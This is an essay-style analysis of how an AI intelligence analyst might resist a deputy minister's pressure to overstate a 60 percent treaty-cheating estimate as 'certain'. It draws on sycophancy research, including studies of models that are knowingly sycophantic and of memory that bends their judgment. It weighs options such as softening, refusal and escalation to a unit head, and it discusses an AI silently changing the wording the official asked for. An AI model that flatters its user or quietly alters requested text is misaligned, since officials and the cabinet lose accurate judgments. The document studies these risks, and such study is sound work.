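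The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who are building an AI-based intelligence team, proposes a middle course. Their analysts record each judgment as structured data, including how reliable a source is and how much weight it deserves. Customers can query this record at any hour through a chat system. The system keeps information about each customer separate from the shared analysis until it composes an answer. A Nordic manufacturer that depends on shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and a Latin American farming company that doesn't would get different answers based on the same judgments.

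The design would protect analysts from one of Pillar's dangers, because they would not need to know who is asking or what that person hopes to hear. The chat system has this information, however, so it could slant how it presents their analysis. A minister who favours sanctions might get an answer that starts with the damage to shipping, while a sceptical colleague gets one that starts with healthy oil sales, and each could conclude that the analysts agreed with them.

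The practitioners also want customers' questions to guide the analysts' priorities. Using the questions this way might solve Kent's problem of the planner who wanted one fact about Java but asked for everything, since people tend to ask a chatbot for exactly what they need. But if analysts could read the questions, a planner who was afraid of revealing the plan would have the same reason to be vague.

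Keeping every judgment as the analyst first made it would let the team score its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a government falls, an analyst who gave that a 70 percent chance scores 0.09, and one who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49. Averaged over many forecasts, such scores would give customers a way to judge analysts besides whether they liked the answers. The practitioners admit that they have no long track record yet. They also leave judgment to humans because they consider a model's explanation of its reasoning an unreliable record of how it reached a conclusion.

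The Pentagon's move to OpenAI is the only clear public example of officials trying another model after a refusal, and in that case a whole department changed suppliers. Individual officials could do it in seconds, because models differ widely in which military questions they refuse, and nobody outside the government would notice. A government that offers staff several models through one service could check its own records for this by counting how often someone sent a declined request to another model in nearly the same words.

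## How close an AI analyst could be without bending its judgment

Officials can switch models within seconds, so they won't keep consulting an AI analyst that is honest but useless. Whether it can be both honest and useful depends partly on whom it works for and what it knows. An invented case makes the options easier to compare.

Suppose two neighbouring states have an agreement that bans medium-range missiles from a strip along their border. A deputy minister in one state wants to leave the agreement, and the cabinet votes on Thursday. Satellite images show new shelters at two of the other state's bases, long enough for the banned missiles, and since spring that state has kept inspectors out of one base. But the shelters would also fit air-defence launchers, which the agreement allows. The evidence supports about a 60 percent chance that the other state is cheating. The deputy minister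 asks the AI to write in the cabinet paper that the other state is certainly cheating.

Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, the American analytic standards, a 60 percent probability is "likely". The strongest term, "almost certain", covers 95 to 99 percent, so the scale does not include "certainly". The table shows six ways the AI could respond. "Softening" here means toning down the doubt to please the deputy minister.

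| Response | What the AI might write | What it preserves | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softening | "It is increasingly hard to find an innocent explanation for the new shelters." | The deputy minister's goodwill | The cabinet thinks the case is nearly proven |
| Caveated answer | "There is about a 60 percent chance that the other state is cheating. The shelters would also fit permitted launchers." | An accurate judgment for every reader | An aide deletes the second sentence |
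| Contingent prediction | "The other state is more likely to open the closed base if other governments join our demand. Leaving first would end our right to ask." | Relevance to the decision | The deputy minister reads it as an argument against him |
| Flag | "'Certainly' goes beyond the evidence. I can write 'probably' and set out the strongest points." | The chance to correct an honest mistake | He types the word in himself, and nobody else knows |
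| Refusal | "I can't write that cheating is certain." | The AI's own accuracy | He asks another system |
| Escalation | To the head of analysis: "The cabinet paper says 'certainly'. Our judgment is 60 percent." | Protection for the cabinet | Officials confide less, and a false alarm harms someone innocent |

Softening is hard to catch because the softened sentence isn't plainly false. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, graders mark an answer down if its opening alone would leave a reader with the user's favoured conclusion because the limits on that conclusion appear only later or in parentheses. The caveated answer in the table would pass because it starts with the number.

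The deputy minister didn't ask for the contingent prediction, but it would let the cabinet learn more from the state's answer to an inspection request than from the word "certainly". Suppose a cheating state would refuse an inspection 80 percent of the time, and an honest one, out of pride or secrecy, 30 percent. A refusal would then raise the estimated chance that the state is cheating from 60 to 80 percent, and agreement would lower it to 30 percent before the inspectors had seen anything.

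### Working apart from the official

In a Kentian arrangement, the AI belongs to an independent analytic unit and judges the evidence without knowing which conclusion the deputy minister wants. This arrangement is extrapolated from the debate, and no agency seems to have proposed it for AI. Public accounts of the CIA's planned assistants don't suggest that the agency will hide officials' preferences from them. The arrangement is also stricter than Kent's own view, since he wanted analysts to know the policymaker's mind. The unit could partly meet that wish by telling the AI that the cabinet will decide whether to stay in the agreement, but not what the deputy minister hopes to hear.

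The best argument for this arrangement is that people who distrust the deputy minister could still believe the estimate. Ministers on both sides of Thursday's vote could base their arguments on the same 60 percent estimate, one of the advantages Davis saw in an independent service.

There is also evidence that hiding a preference works better than telling a model to ignore it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave two models both sides of 60 private disputes, such as a quarrel between roommates about cleaning, and varied which side they described as the user's. Both models tended to favour the user, and both remained significantly biased when told to ignore which side was the user's. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 began to favour the other party. An AI analyst with a similar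 instruction might also slant its judgment, for example by putting the chance of cheating at 45 percent to show its independence.

The drawback is that the unit may answer a question the cabinet is no longer considering. Kerbel and Olcott quote Donald Russell, an assistant secretary of state in the 1940s, who warned that policy recommendations from researchers outside operations were likely to be "theoretical judgments with little basis in reality". If nobody tells the AI that the deputy minister is about to give up the right to inspections, it might never mention inspections.

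### Working beside the official

In a Kendallian arrangement, the AI works in the deputy minister's office, knows that he wants to leave and why, and offers contingent predictions. Published proposals come close to this. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, proposes putting human analysts in policy offices at every level so that they and the officials can develop their understanding together. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* recommends that agencies build machine-assisted forecasting into policymakers' own work. Its example is an ambassador who has 30 minutes before a meeting to query a system, test an assumption against other scenarios and get a validated assessment.

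The main advantage of closeness is earlier advice. The deputy minister probably started thinking about leaving months before the vote. An AI in his office could have suggested an inspection then, when he had made no speeches and could still change his mind without embarrassment. By the time he asks for the word "certainly", an outside unit can offer him little except a correction.

Gomez accepts that closeness carries some risk of slanted analysis, but thinks the ethic of objectivity that American analysts have developed over 75 years is probably strong enough to resist it. An AI system would have to learn that resistance in training, and the tests of models on data analysis suggest that knowing the desired result can be enough to shift a model's estimate.

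### Dividing the work

A divided arrangement gives the two jobs to separate processes, which could be two copies of one model. One process talks to the deputy minister and learns what he wants, when the cabinet votes and which options are open. It then writes questions that leave out his preference: whether the other state is keeping banned missiles in the strip, what else could explain the shelters, and how that state would respond if this country stayed, demanded an inspection, suspended the agreement or left.

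The other process receives only those questions and the evidence. It answers 60 percent, gives its reasons and makes a forecast for each option. The system locks that answer before the process that has information about the deputy minister writes the paper. Because the questions list every option, the judging process can make contingent predictions without being told which option he favours.

The full arrangement is hypothetical, but published sources describe parts of it. The chat system described in The Cipher Brief works on a similar principle, with human analysts making the judgments. Gomez describes a human version in which analysts at the home agency support colleagues who work in policy offices.

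Researchers have also tested two of the steps on models. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used 40 debatable questions on subjects such as hobbies and health. Three models were far more sycophantic when a user asserted something than when the user asked about it, and the effect grew as the user sounded more certain. Having one model turn the assertion into a question for another model to answer reduced sycophancy more than an instruction not to be sycophantic did. The questions had no clear right answers, so the experiment could not show whether the rewriting also made answers more accurate.

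Christian and Mazor tested how the two processes interact by giving each model the answer of a copy that did not know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79 percent of the time, but more often when the copy's answer favoured the user (83 percent) than when it did not (76 percent). Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. In the treaty case, a process that could rewrite the judgment might leave a welcome estimate alone and adjust an unwelcome one. Ordinary software should therefore copy the figure into the paper and record any objection from the process that writes the text.

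A ministry also could not leave the separation up to the AI. When models could choose whether to consult a blind copy about the disputes, they rarely did, and when they did, they often gave it too little information.

Slant could still enter in two ways. The process that talks to the deputy minister also picks the questions, so it could ask for signs of cheating without asking for signs of compliance. A fixed form that always includes both questions would help. The same process also decides what comes first in the paper, and the *FIGS* rule about the reader who stops early would be a reasonable check on that choice.

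### A graded response to the request

Whichever arrangement the ministry chooses, a person or an AI still has to answer the deputy minister. One possible policy combines Davis's working rules for analysts with what Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do. The AI would keep helping with the decision, keep its judgment at 60 percent, refuse only to write the false sentence, and escalate rarely, through a channel that everyone knew about beforehand.

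Much of the AI's help would be showing the deputy minister that he may not need certainty. Suppose that staying in an agreement the other state is breaking would do his country 30 units of harm, and that leaving one it is keeping would do 20. Leaving is then the better choice if the chance of cheating is above 20/(20 + 30), or 40 percent, so an estimate of 60 percent is enough. If leaving a working agreement would do 90 units of harm, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and 60 percent no longer justifies leaving. The AI can work through these sums with him and draft the best honest argument for leaving without changing the estimate. The cabinet could then argue about the size of each harm, which is for politicians to judge.

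The rule about holding the judgment fixed needs an exception for new evidence. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a user's stated belief can itself be evidence, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. If the deputy minister says he has seen a report the AI has not, the AI should ask what it contains. If an agent has seen missiles in a shelter, the estimate should rise. If the deputy minister cannot share the report, the AI can note in its paper that he cites reporting the analysts have not seen, and leave the estimate at 60 percent. If he only repeats that he is sure, neither the estimate nor the paper should change.

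Models may be bad at making this distinction. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models often moved towards a claim in the prompt even when it wasn't presented as the user's own belief. When a seemingly reliable source contradicted the user, they more often sided with the source. So a memo from the deputy minister's office, filed among the evidence, might shift the estimate as much as his request would, or more if it looked authoritative. The file should show who wrote each document and what that person had observed.

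An AI that refuses to write a false sentence also has to refuse to write several true ones that leave the same false impression. Judging the overall impression is harder than spotting the word "certainly", and refusing on that basis will sometimes annoy an official who has done nothing wrong.

The deputy minister can still edit the paper himself. Curlee recalls that in Baghdad in March 2005 a general sat down at her laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and told her to print the result, which she did, because he was due to speak to the president within the hour. A stored judgment would have let someone compare the two versions later, though it would not have stopped him.

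That comparison also suggests when an AI analyst should escalate. The AI has nothing to report if the deputy minister drops the request or tells the cabinet that he personally is certain. But if the paper goes out under the analytic unit's name with "certainly" in it, the AI can send both texts to the head of the unit. It would be reporting a mismatch between two documents, not guessing at anyone's motives, so it should raise fewer false alarms than a system that reports suspicious requests.

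The American ombudsman answers to leaders who may be the source of the pressure, so Curlee wants Congress to give the office the protections of an inspector general and direct access to the oversight committees, and to require written notice before an ombudsman is removed. An AI's report would need the same protections, because the official it embarrassed might otherwise have the system reconfigured.

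### Whether familiarity would bend the judgment

A follower of Kent would doubt that the estimate could stay at 60 percent for long. They would expect an AI that helps the deputy minister every day to gradually start reading the evidence as he does, well before he asks for anything improper. Experiments on models that remember their users give this worry some support.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each. They then asked five models for personal advice with and without information from those conversations. A short profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change.

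The effect may be smaller on factual questions. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to a mistaken belief that a user expressed in conversations written for the study. For GPT-5.2, the rate on science and medical questions was 1.1 percent when the model saw the whole conversation and at most 3.7 percent when it used a commercial memory system. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7 percent to as much as 41.2 percent. Whether the shelters hold missiles is a factual question, but the evidence leaves more room for opinion than a science exam does, so the science result may understate the effect in this case.

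The memory system with the worst moral result added only about 47 tokens, or a few dozen words, to each prompt. Bensal and colleagues think the main problem is that such systems keep what the user believed and discard the correction. Suppose the AI told the deputy minister on Monday that the shelters would also fit permitted launchers. By Thursday its memory might hold only his view that the shelters contain missiles. Storing the AI's own replies, or a summary of the whole exchange, reduced the problem. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching off long-term memory also cut sycophancy substantially.

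A ministry could therefore let an AI analyst remember the deputy minister's schedule and options but not his opinions, although the same sentence often contains both kinds of information. Separating them matters less in the divided arrangement, because the judging process has no memory of him. These experiments show that information about a user can bend a model's answers, but none followed a model for months, so they don't show whether the effect grows over time.

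An estimate can also drift through editing. Five requests that each added four points could move it from 60 to 80 percent without changing the word "likely", so the paper should give the number as well. A practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments objects in The Cipher Brief that neither people nor AI models can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. That is a fair criticism of the number as a forecast, but even a rough number makes changes to the estimate easier to see.

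### Whether resistance would drive officials away

A supporter of Kendall would reply that the deputy minister can get his sentence elsewhere. Curlee describes how, before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans sent raw intelligence to senior officials outside the normal channels. Gomez argues that policymakers now act as their own analysts, drawing on news, contacts abroad and direct conversations with foreign leaders. If the AI resists too openly, the cabinet may hear "certainly" from someone who never looked at the shelters, and perhaps nobody in the room will suggest an inspection.

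The objection is weaker if the deputy minister wants the analytic unit's name on the sentence, which another chatbot cannot supply, and stronger if he has not yet decided and just finds the AI tiresome. An analyst that questioned every strong adjective would lose his attention over trivia, so it should flag only wording that would change what a reader believes about the cheating.

It would be a mistake for the AI to hide its resistance, though. If it avoided a quarrel by quietly writing "probably" where he had asked for "certainly", he might take the word for a slip and correct it. Or he might discover that the system changes what he asks for without telling him, which would give him a better reason to stop using it than an honest objection would.

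If open resistance reduces an analyst's access more than was assumed in the access calculation, the Kendallian objection could outweigh the gain in honesty. An experiment with officials could measure the loss of access.

### A trial to compare the arrangements

Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force wing, asks how to verify that language models meet the American analytic standards, including independence from politics. But compliance alone would be a weak measure. According to Burgman, Marcoci and Vercammen (2018) in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, one assumption behind those standards is that good reasoning is linked to accuracy. A trial of AI analysts should therefore also check their answers against what happened.

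Researchers could collect questions about treaty compliance, ceasefires and elections that were resolved after the models' training ended. For each question, they would assemble the evidence available before the outcome. They would divide the questions into sets of similar difficulty so that serving or recently retired officials could use all three arrangements on comparable problems.

Each official would get a brief saying that the minister hopes for one answer, hopes for the opposite, or has no preference, and would pass this on when asking for help. The researchers would assign the preference at random, so it carried no information about the truth. *SWAY* (2026) measures sycophancy similarly, by nudging a model towards and away from the same position. Most models in that test moved with the nudge, but Claude Haiku on average moved slightly against it on debate questions. The trial should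 therefore count movement in either direction as slant.

Some requests should attribute the same opinion to a newspaper instead of the minister, as *BASIL* suggests, to separate deference from ordinary updating. Others should vary how confident the minister sounds, because the evidence on this conflicts. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions. They found that the user's authority mattered little but that confidence was among the strongest influences, unlike in *Talked Out of the Truth*.

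Accuracy scores alone would miss a good deal of slant. Suppose events like the cheating in the treaty case happen 60 percent of the time. An analyst who always says 60 percent gets an average Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better, and one who always says 70 percent gets 0.25. Researchers would need about 750 questions to detect that difference reliably. An analyst who always said "certainly" would be much easier to spot, with a score of 0.40. Researchers could detect a ten-point slant with about 30 questions by comparing the estimates given under opposite preferences, if the slant varied by around 20 points from one question to the next.

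To measure reuse, the researchers would let officials choose, before each new task, between the system they had just used, a more agreeable one and no AI. To measure influence, they would have officials record a decision before and after reading the assessment, then check whether the changes improved the decisions. They should also record waiting times, since the divided arrangement runs more than one process and an official with ten minutes may not wait for it.

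The trial should last several months, and the Kendallian system should keep its memory of the official throughout. If familiarity gradually bends the system's judgment, its answers should be more slanted in the last weeks than in the first. If resistance drives officials away, they should switch to the agreeable system more often after a flag or refusal than after a welcome answer.

Half of the officials should also have to announce a position to a mock cabinet before they see any assessment. Rovner's account of politicization implies that these officials would be harder to persuade than the rest under every arrangement. If that proved true, a ministry might gain more by getting an honest estimate to the deputy minister before his first speech than by changing how close the AI is to him.
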